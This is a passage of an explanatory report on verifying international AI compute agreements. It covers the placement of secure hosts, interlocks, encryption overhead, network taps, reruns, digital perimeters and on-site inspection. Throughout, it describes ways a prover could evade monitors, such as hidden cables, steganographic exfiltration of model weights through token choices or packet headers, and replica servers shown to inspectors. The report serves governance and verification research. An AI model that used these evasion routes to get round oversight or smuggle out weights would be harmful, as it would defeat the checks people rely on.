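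From either position, the host might be able to read the accelerator's memory over PCIe, with the same weaknesses as a NIC. The module isn't on the main data path, so it can't compare what it reads with the traffic.

The module can also measure power draw, which is a useful cross-check because the prover can't easily falsify it without physically modifying the hardware. If a tray that supposedly holds four GPUs draws enough power for six, the verifier should investigate. But power readings are poor evidence of firmware versions or cabling.

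### On the host CPU

A secure host on the CPU is a program in a trusted execution environment. It needs no new hardware, so it is the fastest to deploy. On a Vera Rubin board, a single link joins the CPU to the GPUs, so the CPU is fewer links away from them than the management module is. This option still comes last here because the prover's operating system and drivers run on the same processor, which gives the prover many more opportunities to interfere.

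The CPU sends the GPU its instructions, so a program there can record which code and data go into a job. The companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are developing such systems. As Petrie and Aarne describe the approach, hardware keys in the CPU and GPU sign a record of the software the machine initially loaded. They also sign a temporary key, which signs any code or data that arrives later. An auditor with the full logs can check them against the signatures.

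The weakness is that the prover can run a forbidden job without this software, and the job won't appear in the logs. Researchers also sometimes find flaws in CPU environments that an attacker can exploit without touching the machine.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) quotes another objection, that data travels between the CPU and GPU in plaintext. NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode now encrypt this data, although on the H100 the encryption adds some delay. Super Protocol (2026), a confidential-computing vendor, notes that Blackwell's multi-GPU mode also encrypts NVLink traffic between GPUs, but the H100 generation's does not.

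### Why each part in between adds work

Suppose a reading passes through n parts between the accelerator and the host, counting links as well as components. For part i, let a_i be what it would cost the prover to corrupt that part unnoticed, and let v_i be what it costs the verifier to rule this out. The prover needs only one weak part, but the verifier has to cover them all:

prover's cost = min(a_1, a_2, ..., a_n)

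verifier's cost = v_1 + v_2 + ... + v_n

The basic argument that distance adds work to verification is that adding a part to the path can't make the prover's task harder or the verifier's easier.

Encryption is very attractive in a large data centre because it brings v_i close to zero for every part that handles only ciphertext. The verifier does not need to attest or examine those parts.

Encryption can replace a check of the cable only if the accelerator's end holds a protected key. Suppose two NICs encrypt everything they send each other, but each accelerator passes data to its own NIC in plaintext. The prover could attach a device between an accelerator and its NIC to feed in false data, which the NIC would encrypt and sign as usual. To prevent this, the verifier must either have a key inside the accelerator or seal the accelerator and NIC together and check the seal. If the prover can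 extract the key, the encryption proves nothing. Even with a safe key, an encrypted link doesn't rule out a second, undeclared one.

The formulas are limited because moving the host usually changes the host as well. The declared building would need a host on each of 100,000 dies. Hosts on the NICs would have to cover about 200,000 network ports. There would be about 50,000 hosts if they were on the CPUs, and only about 25,000 if they were on the management modules and each tray had one. A verifier who has to examine hosts by hand may therefore have less work when they are farther from the dies, although each reading is less reliable.

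Of the prover's claims, the one about connections suffers most from distance, because a host can report only on the links it can monitor.

### The interlock

A host off the data path has to request its readings, and the prover may be able to falsify the replies. Petrie and Aarne propose an interlock, which is a host placed on the path so that everything entering or leaving the accelerator must pass through it.

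When data arrives from the network, the interlock holds it briefly in a buffer, decrypts it with the sender's key and checks that it is authentic. It can record who sent the data and how much, and can refuse to pass the data on. Outgoing results take the same route in reverse, and the interlock encrypts them so that only approved recipients can read them.

The verifier doesn't need to trust the accelerator for this, or even to know how it works, because the interlock handles the data itself. This would help with chips whose designers won't share their plans. But the design fails if there is any way around the interlock. Data sent over NVLink would bypass an interlock on the NIC, so the verifier would need another interlock on the NVLink connections or an enclosure around everything they join.

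An interlock also has to be fast. On an H100, it would have to keep up with 128 gigabytes per second if it handled only PCIe traffic, 900 on NVLink, and about 3,000 between the accelerator and its memory. Engineers might have to redesign it for each new generation of chips, more often than they would a power meter. A simpler version would read the data in the buffer and leave the encryption to other hardware. Ansari says published work has not addressed how much performance a chip would lose if all its traffic passed through a guarantee processor.

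### Forming an encrypted cluster

Accelerators that train a model together must exchange data, so their interlocks need a way to agree on keys. In the procedure that Petrie and Aarne suggest, agreeing on keys also produces a record of which accelerators are connected. It has seven steps:

1. The operator declares which accelerators will send data to which others, with a unique identifier for each.
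2. The guarantee processor at each accelerator uses this declaration to list the recipients it needs to send data to.
3. It obtains the recipients' public keys. It can look them up in a local table, or it can ask an outside governance system for permission. In the latter case the reply includes the keys and an approval certificate, and may limit bandwidth or time.
4. It generates a random session key and loads it into the encryption hardware on its outgoing path.
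5. It encrypts the session key with each approved recipient's public key and sends it to them.
6. Each recipient decrypts the session key and can check that the sender has approval.
7. Each recipient loads the approved session keys into the hardware that decrypts its incoming data.

The slow public-key calculations happen only during setup. After that, the accelerators use a much faster method in which the same key encrypts and decrypts.

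The procedure could enforce the rule limiting chips to groups of 128. The governance system would approve fast connections only within a group and set a low bandwidth limit on all other connections. A hidden bridge between two groups would be useless, because the other group's interlocks couldn't decrypt the data it carried. For traffic that passes through interlocks, the verifier could then read a list of approved connections instead of tracing cables.

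Setup is manageable for a group of that size. If every accelerator sends to every other, each one encrypts its session key 127 times, for a total of 16,256 encryptions. With 100,000 accelerators, each would encrypt its key nearly 100,000 times, for a total of about 10 billion. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that this could become a significant burden in very large clusters and suggest that a central approval service could reduce it.

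Each accelerator uses a single session key for all its recipients, which is efficient because AI jobs often send the same data to many chips. However, every recipient then holds the sender's key. In a fully connected group of 128, an attacker who broke into one host could read and forge messages from the other 127. Occasional signatures with each sender's private key would expose forgeries but wouldn't stop the eavesdropping. Some network switches also perform calculations on the data passing through them, and would need their own keys and guarantee processors.

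### What the encryption costs

Petrie and Aarne estimate the cost for an H100 using AES-256, a standard encryption method. It applies 14 rounds of about four operations to each byte, which they round to 50 operations. Authentication adds about half as much again, for a total of 75 operations per byte. An H100 can perform 1.98 × 10^15 simple eight-bit operations per second, so encrypting B bytes per second takes up this share of its capacity:

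share = 75 × B / (1.98 × 10^15)

| Traffic to encrypt | Bytes per second | Operations per second | Share of H100 capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe | 1.28 × 10^11 | 9.6 × 10^12 | 0.5% |
| NVLink | 9 × 10^11 | 6.75 × 10^13 | 3.4% |
| Memory (HBM) | 3 × 10^12 | 2.25 × 10^14 | 11.4% |

The published formula for PCIe mistakenly uses the memory bandwidth, which would give 11 per cent. The published figure of 0.5 per cent is correct for a bandwidth of 128 gigabytes per second.

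These are order-of-magnitude figures for the extra computing power, energy or board space, and training wouldn't necessarily slow down by the same percentage. Dedicated circuits could do the work more efficiently and prepare much of the encryption before the data arrives, which would keep the delay small.

Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that a cost increase of 1 to 2 per cent would be tolerable in typical scenarios, 5 per cent if regulations require it, and 20 per cent with high-level political support. Encryption costs more the closer the interlock is to the die. If the shares above are a fair guide to cost, operators might accept encrypted PCIe without much complaint, but would probably encrypt NVLink only if the law required it. Encrypting all memory traffic would need strong political backing.

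A cheaper alternative is to authenticate only a random sample of the data. The sender attaches a tag to every block, but only some of the tags are real, and an attacker can't tell which. If the recipient checks a fraction q of the blocks, the chance that m altered blocks all escape detection is

(1 − q)^m

Checking one block in a hundred would cut the authentication work to about a hundredth. If 100 blocks were altered, the check would miss all of them about 37 per cent of the time; if 500 were altered, it would do so less than 1 per cent of the time. However, this method leaves the data readable to anyone on the path, and a prover who needs to change only a few blocks could easily escape detection.

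### What it costs to be close

Putting the host on the die requires the accelerator's manufacturer to share proprietary designs or do the work itself. A verifier also has trouble checking the result. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) examines the security system on NVIDIA's GPUs, but its experiments could modify only one component, a part of the driver, because NVIDIA hasn't published the source code for the rest of the system. The paper relies on reasoned speculation for some of the other components.

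The designers of a separate guarantee processor could publish its complete design, and inspectors could compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. For further assurance, the server could use three of these processors from different manufacturers and go with the majority when they disagree. A host on the accelerator die could have some of these advantages if the manufacturer put it in a self-contained block and published the block's design. Auditors would still have to confirm that the block's connections to the surrounding proprietary circuitry were as described.

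New silicon would also take years to develop and deploy. Petrie and Aarne allow 1 to 4 years to add a host to all leading accelerator designs. Using data from Epoch AI, a research institute, they estimate that older chips would remain useful for the most advanced AI work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If manufacturers started in January 2027, the older chips would stop being useful for that work between the autumn of 2030 and the end of 2034. Ansari cites a similar estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years for deployment.

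The design stage might be shorter than these ranges suggest. According to the account in ACM Queue, the request for the H100's confidential-computing features came late in the chip's hardware development, and NVIDIA's teams still managed to include them. But a willing manufacturer can do little to shorten the years customers take to replace their old chips.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that a retrofit or firmware update could be ready in 2 to 4 years, after a research effort costing $10 million to $100 million, if integration is straightforward. This estimate isn't directly comparable with the 3.7 to 7.9 years, because it covers the time until deployment, while the longer range covers the time until unmodified chips stop mattering. The timeline also depends on cooperation from data-centre operators. The largest cloud companies have built their own network and encryption systems, which would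 be expensive to replace.

Petrie and Aarne wanted hosts ready for large-scale use by 2027, but they estimated in April 2025 that only the quickest retrofit would meet that date. A year later, *The Open-Weight Paradox* reported that full governance built into the chip was still unavailable for most hardware. A new block of silicon can't be added to the die of an accelerator that is already in a rack, so the verifier has to use firmware, replace another part of the server or put the host outside the server.

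## Placing the secure host outside the server

A secure host outside the server can't read an accelerator's memory or instructions directly, so it has to rely mostly on network traffic, supplemented by readings from power meters and other sensors. But this placement lets the prover keep the chips it already owns, and the host can be simple enough for outsiders to examine.

A secure host outside the server belongs where traffic leaves an enclosed group of machines, which might be a rack, several racks or a whole building. Trusted machines elsewhere, possibly in another country, would do the checks that need more computing power.

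### From the rack to the edge of the building

A pod is a group of dozens to hundreds of accelerators that work together on one job. A single Vera Rubin rack, with its 72 GPUs, could be one. Harack and colleagues suggest enclosing each pod and sending all its outside traffic through a gateway. The gateway can record the prompts and files that enter and the answers and models that leave. The gradients that the rack's GPUs exchange over NVLink never reach the gateway, so the verifier has to infer what happened inside the pod from its inputs and outputs.

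An enclosure also makes it easier to check the claim about connections. Once inspectors have examined a pod, they no longer need to trace every cable inside it, as long as data can leave only through the gateway. The gateway could enforce the rule about groups of 128 chips by limiting bandwidth between pods. Repairs would make the check harder to maintain, because more than one chip would fail every day in the declared building. Technicians would often have to open pods, and an inspector would have to watch each time to keep the check reliable.

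Farther from the server, the verifier could attach network taps, which copy the traffic on a cable without interrupting it. Taps on the back-end network between racks would capture gradients, which are direct evidence of training. But 100,000 GPUs, each sending up to 0.45 terabytes per second, could put 45,000 terabytes on that network every second. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Cankaya expects that taps there would have to record random samples. Taps on the front-end network would have far less to record, and the text they capture is easier to interpret than gradients.

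A secure host at the edge of the building can cover every pod at once. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe a gateway for all the links between a data centre and the outside world. They would place it just behind the machines that remove the internet's encryption, so that it receives requests and answers in plaintext and can hash them. If the traffic is still encrypted there, the gateway hashes the ciphertext and the prover keeps the keys for later. The gateway receives no traffic between racks, so a forbidden training run could continue for weeks, and the gateway would record evidence only when someone tried to take the results out.

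The declared building would need about 1,389 gateways with one per rack, or about 350 with one per four-rack pod. A few might be enough at the edge, since each can handle several links, but Cankaya and colleagues expect to divide the work among more devices because tracking every connection takes a lot of memory. Moving the gateways outward gives the verifier fewer devices to guard, but a larger enclosure to keep closed and more activity to infer.

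### How a distant host checks a computation

To find out which computation produced the recorded traffic, the verifier needs its content, which the prover wants to keep secret. A cryptographic commitment lets the prover keep it secret for now. The verifier receives a hash of the data, and if the prover later reveals data that gives the same hash, it must be the data that originally crossed the boundary.

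Cankaya follows a single chatbot request through such a system. As the request and the answer cross the boundary, the tap hashes them along with everything else on the cable and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The tap adds no timestamps, because their last digits could carry a hidden message. Instead, both sides record when the hashes arrive. The prover stores the plaintext and keeps a manifest, a list of the hashes that belong to each request.

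At any later time, the verifier can pick some of the hashes at random. The prover must then give the matching plaintext to a closed set of trusted machines, along with details of the model and settings it claims to have used. The machines confirm that the plaintext matches the hashes, then rerun the declared model on the same request and compare the new answer with the recorded one. If the answers agree, the machines check whether the job was allowed, for example whether the model was on an approved list. The verifier receives the verdict but not the plaintext.

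Rerunning a large model takes accelerators, which brings back the problem of trusting complicated chips. Cankaya would give the accelerator the request but not the recorded answer, so a compromised accelerator would have to do the calculation and couldn't just copy the answer. A small, simple computer would then compare the accelerator's result with the recorded answer.

A prover that can't supply plaintext to match a hash fails the check. If the rerun gives a different answer, someone has to investigate, because the prover may have lied about the model or the equipment may have malfunctioned. The trusted machines should come from different suppliers, and if their results differ, they release nothing.

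The verifier needs to rerun only a small share of the work. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random challenges have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there are. If only one in a million is false, the chance falls to about 0.3 per cent. Reruns are therefore better at detecting a large training run than a single forbidden question.

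The prover has to store everything the gateway hashes. A chatbot usually sends its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the packaging adds about 200 bytes to each token. A building that produced a million tokens a second would have to store about 17 terabytes of packaging a day, or 6,300 a year, which is not a lot for the owner of 100,000 accelerators.

Both sides also have to rely on the tap, the verifier to hash all the traffic and the prover to send out nothing except hashes. Cankaya and colleagues address this with optical splitters, fibres whose glass cores are fused so that the light continues down two cables. One splitter gives the prover a copy of everything the tap sends, which it checks by recalculating the hashes from its own record of the traffic. The prover's equipment also retransmits the hashes at different times, in case the tap was signalling through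 tiny delays, and another splitter lets the verifier confirm that the prover changed only the timing. Each side has to trust only its own processors and the glass, which inspectors can examine under a microscope.

### A neutral data centre

The prover and verifier could together build, examine and guard a neutral data centre for the trusted machines. Harack and colleagues think the best location may be a country not strongly aligned with either side. The centre would receive the commitments, the plaintext that the prover reveals and the verifier's secret tests, and would delete the data after producing a verdict. Scher and Thiergart suggest rerunning part of the declared work in a data centre that all parties trust not to leak it, as one way to check a site's register of chip activities.

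The centre receives nothing from the prover's accelerators, so it depends entirely on the monitors at the prover's site. If a hidden cable bypasses those monitors, the centre will rerun the declared work and find it correct, but it will have no evidence of the undeclared work.

The neutral centre would also handle some of both states' most valuable secrets. Each state might insist on being able to wipe or destroy every memory device in the building without the other's consent. Harack and colleagues say that such a facility faces security problems with no publicly known robust solution, and they think AI verification depends heavily on whether it is feasible. Several centres in different countries would at least prevent one host government from winning concessions by threatening to shut its centre down.

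Cankaya prefers to put the trusted machines inside the prover's own data centre, where they might fill as few as three racks. Confidential data would then never leave the building, even in encrypted form. But the verifier's equipment would handle the prover's secrets on site, and the two sides would have to guard another small facility in every monitored data centre. Distance has little effect on the choice, because reruns can wait for days and a centre on another continent is technically about as good as one next door.

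States could go further and run some of their ordinary AI work in neutral data centres. The verification machines would be in the same building, and a state that left the treaty would lose its chips there. This would make the promise more credible, but states will probably be slow to agree.

Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually make the trusted machines unnecessary. They let the prover show mathematically that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the private data used in it. Cankaya reports that a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one GPU to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. At that speed, 3,200 proofs would take one GPU about 30 days, which is trivial for the declared building. But the most advanced models are much larger, and today's proofs don't reproduce the rounding errors of a real accelerator.

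### Inexact reruns and hidden data

Rounding errors are a problem for every kind of rerun. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. In a common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. A GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the hardware, the software and how many requests it is processing at once. A tiny difference can change one word of an answer, which can then change all the text after it.

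A verifier who tolerates these differences gives the prover somewhere to hide data. Harack and colleagues mention the last digits of timestamps and other numbers, which a verifier would normally assume to be noise. The prover could also hide data in the choice of words in chatbot answers. Suppose the building produces a million tokens a second, and the prover can hide one bit in each by choosing between two almost equally likely words. A 500-gigabyte model is 4 trillion bits, so the prover could smuggle it out in 46 days. If more accurate reruns left room for only a hundredth of a bit per token, the smuggling would take almost 13 years.

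*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes measuring that room directly. The trusted machines would estimate how well a permitted computation predicts each output token. The better the prediction, the less undeclared information the token can carry. Petrie and Aarne suggest something similar for data entering their interlock. Small amounts could enter unexplained, but a log would keep them from adding up to a large one.

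Cankaya argues that exact reruns are possible if the prover records the chip model, the exact model weights, the software versions, how the work was divided among chips and how many requests the chips processed together. Only the number of requests changes from moment to moment, and it is easy to log. With these records, other hardware could imitate the original rounding. Cankaya has demonstrated this with Qwen3 4B, a small language model, using software that isn't yet optimised for speed. A small model is a weak test because the largest models run on many chips at once. Harack and colleagues say exact reruns might be possible but difficult.

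Data can also be hidden in network packets, because their headers contain fields that the sender fills with arbitrary numbers, such as the starting number for counting data in a connection. The gateway of Cankaya and colleagues would overwrite these fields with random numbers from a coin-flip protocol, in which both sides contribute to the result and neither can choose it. Users' prompts are harder, because rewriting them might make the answers worse. They leave that problem open, so a prover could still bring in data hidden in prompts.

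### Testing whether all the computing was declared

Reruns can check only work that appears in the records. Baker and colleagues propose testing for unrecorded work with power meters and other analogue sensors. The verifier adds up the computation in the declared jobs, estimates how much power it should have used and compares the estimate with the readings.

The estimate would have to be very accurate. The declared building uses about 250 megawatts, so 1 per cent is 2.5 megawatts, enough for 1,000 chips. If the estimate could be wrong by 5 per cent, the prover could hide the work of 5,000 chips, more than twice as many as DeepSeek used to train V3. The prover might also declare wasteful versions of its jobs and use the spare capacity for something else. Baker and colleagues list predicting a job's power use and detecting jobs designed to deceive a rerun among the research still to be done.

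Harack and colleagues cite evidence that power readings taken 1,000 times a second can leak data from a GPU even when it uses confidential computing. Averages over longer periods are safer. Harack and colleagues also point out that even detailed readings can't yet reliably show what kind of work is running. Heat, sound and vibration sensors could provide separate evidence, and a prover would have to falsify all of it consistently.

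Cankaya describes another test, in which the verifier fills an accelerator's memory with random data and then requests random pieces of it. If the memory holds all the data, it has no space for a hidden model. The prover could cheat by storing the data on another machine, but fetching it would take 1 to 2 microseconds, compared with about 0.1 microseconds from local memory.

The test works only if the measuring device is close to the memory. The random variation in reply times might be small enough to reveal the extra microsecond at the server's own network port, but probably not behind several busy switches. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that this method can distinguish one server's memory from another's. Filling a whole pod's memory would also take tens of minutes, and filling its drives would take hours more. The pod couldn't do normal work during that time.

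### Four digital perimeters

A digital perimeter is a boundary that data can't cross without the verifier noticing. Harack and colleagues describe four versions, all of which require inspectors to have established that the hardware inside has no other way to communicate. The site must also control staff access and keep people from bringing in extra equipment.

A data centre with an **air gap** has no connection to the outside. Couriers bring in encrypted files and deliver the keys separately. Removing the cables is fairly easy, but the verifier must also assume that no radio signal, sound or member of staff carries data out. Harack and colleagues are unsure how anyone could reliably verify such a site, since the evidence also has to get out. An air gap also won't work for a company that sells a chatbot over the internet.

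**Network verification** allows connections but commits to all the traffic on them. It relies on every cable that leaves the site having a monitor that nobody can tamper with. The verifier can also put gateways on the pods inside the site, so that a prover who cheats digitally has to defeat at least two devices with separate roots of trust. This protection is much weaker if the prover has physical access to the gateways.

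In a **cryptographic boundary**, the gateway uses two keys, one from each side, to encrypt everything that leaves. Neither side can read the output without the other's consent, so it matters less if someone copies a file on its way out. The verifier must assume that the gateway is secure, that no data leaves without passing through it and that nobody can steal the keys. This version works well for newly trained models, which could stay locked until the neutral data centre had checked them, but poorly for ordinary chatbot answers, which customers need to read immediately.

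The **combined version** commits to all the traffic and encrypts it with both keys. The commitments help to reveal unauthorised copying, and the encryption protects any copy made anyway. This version still needs a sealed building and secure gateways, because a hidden cable that bypassed the gateways would defeat both protections.

Even with a working perimeter, the verifier can't know the full meaning of the data that crosses it, so Harack and colleagues would combine the perimeter with reruns or with attestation from the chips.

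### A container at an unknown location

Harack and colleagues suggest that militaries wanting to keep the location of their chips secret put them in an ordinary shipping container. Engineers from both sides would examine the hardware at a jointly guarded facility, close the container and switch on its monitors. The prover could then take it anywhere. The container would send commitments about its work and evidence that nobody had opened it. These messages would travel through the prover's own network, which would disguise where they came from. The prover would also have to delay them, since a fast reply would show that the container was nearby.

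The host is part of the container, so its distance from the chips stays the same wherever the container goes. The verifier gives up checking the claim about location but can keep checking the other claims.

If the container lost contact for longer than an agreed number of seconds, the prover would have to bring it in for reinspection. The verifier couldn't go to the container without learning its location. Inspectors could distinguish a broken cable from deliberate tampering only by examining the container. If the container took two weeks to arrive, the verifier would depend on the seals to show what had happened during that time.

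The monitors might also reveal the container's location. A verifier could set off an electromagnetic pulse or a small earthquake and note exactly when the container's sensors detected it. After a few such events in different places, the verifier could calculate where the container was. Shielding and less precise sensors would make this harder. The prover could also insist that only trusted machines process the readings and that those machines release only a verdict.

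Nobody could open the container for repairs in the field. At a replacement rate of 0.45 per cent a year, two racks of 72 chips each would lose about two chips every three years, which the prover could cover with spare capacity. Other parts would fail as well. Harack and colleagues call the idea highly speculative and acknowledge that a military might refuse to commit to every byte. They suggest that states could instead agree to use containers only for running finished models, and keep major training in large data centres at known locations.

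### The case for staying off the chip

A closer host is better only if the verifier can trust it, and two rival states might never trust the same advanced chip. According to Harack and colleagues, nobody can verify the entire structure of a finished leading-edge chip, and techniques that might do so would destroy the chip. Cankaya points out that researchers have built hidden flaws into chips by changing only how the silicon is doped with other elements. Such flaws add no circuits and are nearly impossible to find, even with an electron microscope. Researchers in nuclear arms control have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, but according to Cankaya, they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

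The earlier formula added up the work of checking every part between the accelerator and the host, but left out the work of checking the host itself. If the host is on the accelerator's die, checking it may take more work than checking all the cables, switches and walls combined. A gateway avoids most of this work, because even if the accelerator has an undiscovered flaw, its output still has to pass through the gateway and match a rerun.

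Outside hosts could also be ready sooner. Harack and colleagues think developers might design, build and deploy off-chip mechanisms after as little as several months of focused work, compared with years for new on-chip mechanisms. Cankaya's goal is a system that costs less than 10 per cent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. Some taps may need new optical parts on the cables, but Cankaya finds in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that these aren't necessary everywhere and that data centres are already moving towards suitable fibre.

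Some of the parts exist. The German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse used 60 commercial devices to tap and record the traffic at its Frankfurt site. Researchers at Rice University reprogrammed a network switch to remove hidden messages from packet headers and timing. The engineering company Amodo Design has run early experiments on wiping memory and is testing whether optical splitters work at the speeds of modern AI networks. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version of the complete gateway in a few months. The paper on unexplained information only outlines a plan for a prototype. Cankaya says the cross-checking between mutually untrusted processors still needs engineering tests and deliberate attempts to break it.

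Baker and colleagues treat network taps and analogue sensors as two separate layers, each of which could eventually verify compliance on its own. They value both because owners could add them to existing chips. But they warn that the strongest taps would need redesigned hardware next to the chips, and that provers could probably get around both layers and the on-chip layer until research makes substantial progress.

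An outside host also requires different work from a host on the die, which specialists can trust only after comparing the chip with its design and examining samples in a laboratory. Cankaya's system needs correct wiring and guarded access, but no deep inspection of silicon. Someone has to continuously monitor the tap cables, the outside perimeter, any suspicious radio or sound signals, and who enters the data centre and which devices they touch. Inspectors also have to take random samples of the splitters and other optical parts. This work is more familiar than searching a chip for hidden flaws, but it has to continue at every site for as long as the agreement lasts.

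Sealing a large building completely is probably unrealistic. Cankaya thinks keeping hidden channels below a few kilobits per second is much more achievable. At one kilobit per second, a 500-gigabyte model would take about 127 years to leak. If each of the 1,389 racks had its own channel of that speed, the leak would take only 33 days, though so many transmitters would be easier to detect. Text is harder to contain, because a single one-kilobit channel can carry about 20 English words each second, so it could send out a forbidden model's answers as fast as anyone could read them.

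Radio signals and power lines are the fastest of these channels. Jamming can drown out radio signals, and filters can block signals on power lines. The filters that governments use to protect secret facilities would work, but manufacturers make them in small numbers and assemble and test them mostly by hand.

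## Inspecting the site

Wherever the verifier puts the secure host, someone eventually has to visit the building to look for undeclared chips and cables. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight plans for AI treaties. Seven include on-site inspectors, six include challenge inspections (which the verifier can demand when it suspects a violation), and five include tamper-proof cameras.

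Ansari thinks physical inspection could be deployed today, although it takes a lot of labour and can't run continuously. Scher and Thiergart also think a regime of visits, registers and cameras is technically feasible now. They expect the difficulty to be political, because states would have to admit foreign inspectors.

### Agreeing on access

Before anyone travels, the two sides have to agree on what the inspectors may enter, touch, photograph and carry, and the prover has to hand over its documents. For US export controls, Avellar and Grunewald list the export licence, a statement of the intended use, an inventory with serial numbers, a rack map, the shipping and receiving logs, and the names and credentials of everyone who will accompany the inspectors. A treaty would also need the building plans, a cabling map and a list of the secure hosts.

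This step gives the inspectors something definite to check the prover's claims against, but it doesn't settle any of those claims. It fails if the prover refuses access or if the documents contradict each other, for example if the map shows 1,389 racks and the receiving logs show 1,450.

The prover will want to protect its secrets. Nuclear inspectors have worked under rules that limited their access, kept parts of an object covered, or let them weigh and measure it from outside without looking at it directly. Harack and colleagues say that negotiators would have to devise equivalents for AI hardware. An older proposal for military drones, in Mittelsteadt's *AI Verification* (2021), might help. It divides a machine into "verification zones", which inspectors may examine, and "quarantine zones", which stay closed. The prover could similarly open a data centre's server halls and close its offices.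 But it could also hide accelerators in a closed room, so the inspectors would need other evidence about the room, such as power and cooling lines too small to support many chips.

### From the walls to the wiring

The inspectors start by comparing the building with its plans. They measure rooms, follow the power feeds and cooling pipes, and find every point where a cable enters. This settles the claim about location and part of the claim that there are no undeclared accelerators, but only for this building. A problem would show up as space or capacity that the plans don't explain, such as a second fibre duct, or cooling for 300 megawatts in a building that supposedly uses 250. Owners often build with room to expand, so the inspectors should ask for an explanation before they allege a violation.

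Next, the inspectors count the hardware. The declared building's 1,389 racks should have room for 100,008 GPUs. Attestation could establish only a minimum number of chips, but a count of racks and trays gives a maximum for the rooms searched, provided that the trays are standard. The inspectors should open some trays to check this. If the minimum and maximum are close, the prover can misstate the number of chips in those rooms only slightly. Empty trays would suggest that some of the declared chips are elsewhere.

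The inspectors also compare the serial numbers of a random sample of chips with the prover's inventory and the manufacturer's records. This supports the claims about the chips' identity and quantity. They look for missing serial numbers, serial numbers that the prover has also declared at another site, and labels that someone has replaced.

Serial numbers are fairly weak evidence by themselves. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server builder Super Micro, one of them an executive, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Avellar and Grunewald write that, according to the indictment, the conspirators had shipped the real servers to China and set out non-working replicas for the inspection, with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm. Inspectors should therefore check people's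 credentials against the list they received in advance, look for tampering on the stickers and make sure the equipment runs.

An inspector without a reliable inventory can still find signs of missing chips. If records suggest that a buyer has received more chips than its only building can hold, at least some of them have probably gone elsewhere.

To check connections, the inspectors follow selected cables from plug to plug and compare them with the cabling map. Under a rule that limits groups to 128 chips, they would look especially for NVLink cables between racks, because two joined racks would make a group of 144. Other warning signs are a device that isn't on the map or a cable that disappears into a wall. The inspectors couldn't trace cables from all of the building's roughly 200,000 network ports by hand in a short visit, but they could work faster by having staff unplug chosen cables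 while a colleague watches which link goes dead at the other end.

### Chips, secure hosts and seals

The inspectors then choose some chips and secure hosts to examine closely. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a chip inspection in which the inspector confirms the serial number, reads the chip's log of its activity and checks the logging mechanism for physical tampering. The inspector can also generate a nonce on the spot and have the chip sign it, which ties the attestation report to the chip in front of them. This settles the claims about identity and firmware for the chips examined. If the chip can't sign, or signs with a different chip's key, it is not the declared chip or someone has altered it.

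Shavit argues that most attacks on hardware damage the chip in ways that the prover would struggle to hide from a later inspection, especially if the chip has tamper-evident packaging. The argument is less convincing for a voltage glitch, which needn't involve cutting into the chip.

How much inspectors have to examine depends on where the secure host is. If it is on the accelerator's die, they would have to send samples to a laboratory. If it is on a network card, they need to confirm that the card is the approved model and is still connected to the right accelerators, then seal the tray. If the hosts are gateways at the edge of the building, inspectors can examine the chips much less closely, but they have to check walls, ducts and cables more strictly.

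Once the inspectors are satisfied, they apply seals. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) puts seals with unique identifiers on nuclear material and examines them on later visits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with explanatory notes, gives the number of these seals as more than 23,000 worldwide. The declared building would need 1,389 seals to put one on each rack, or about 25,000 to put one on each compute tray, which is more than that worldwide figure. Sealing each tray would also mean that technicians had to break a seal more than once a day to replace failed chips.

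A seal can be as cheap as adhesive glitter and photographs, which Harack and colleagues mention as a way to identify chips. The flakes settle in a random pattern that is hard to copy, so an inspector can check the chip against an earlier photograph.

Seals and cameras let inspectors keep relying on what they have already established about the number of chips, their connections and their enclosures. A broken seal or a gap in the video shows the verifier which racks to examine again, though it doesn't prove cheating. Monitoring the entrances also helps, because a building has far fewer doors than racks. If a guard records every chip that enters or leaves, any chip found inside without an entry record came in another way.

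Harack and colleagues would add overlapping sensors, such as infrared cameras, acoustic detectors, radar and accelerometers, that could detect tampering but not what the chips were computing. They say this monitoring, done correctly, does not affect the prover's security. Doing it correctly may be hard. Sensor readings can leak data or reveal a location, so the prover would want to examine every sensor and limit its precision.

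The draft treaty calls for continuous on-site verification. Its notes cite American meat producers, who can't slaughter animals unless government inspectors are present. The START I arms control treaty is also a precedent, since it provided for continuous monitoring of some facilities.

Finally, the inspectors record a baseline. It should include photographs marked with the time and place, the checked rack and cable maps, the seal numbers, the attestation results, and any discrepancies with the prover's explanations. Both sides could sign it and keep a hash so that neither can change it unnoticed. Every later check depends on the baseline, although it doesn't prove any further claim itself. Cameras and seals reveal only what has changed since the first visit, so an undeclared cable that the inspectors miss then will look normal afterward.

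### What a visit can't establish

Inspectors on site can find what a signed report leaves out, such as an unlisted accelerator, an unrecorded cable or an opened enclosure. They have to open racks, because AI chips, as Scher and Thiergart note, lack notable physical features and are hard to tell from other computers at a distance.

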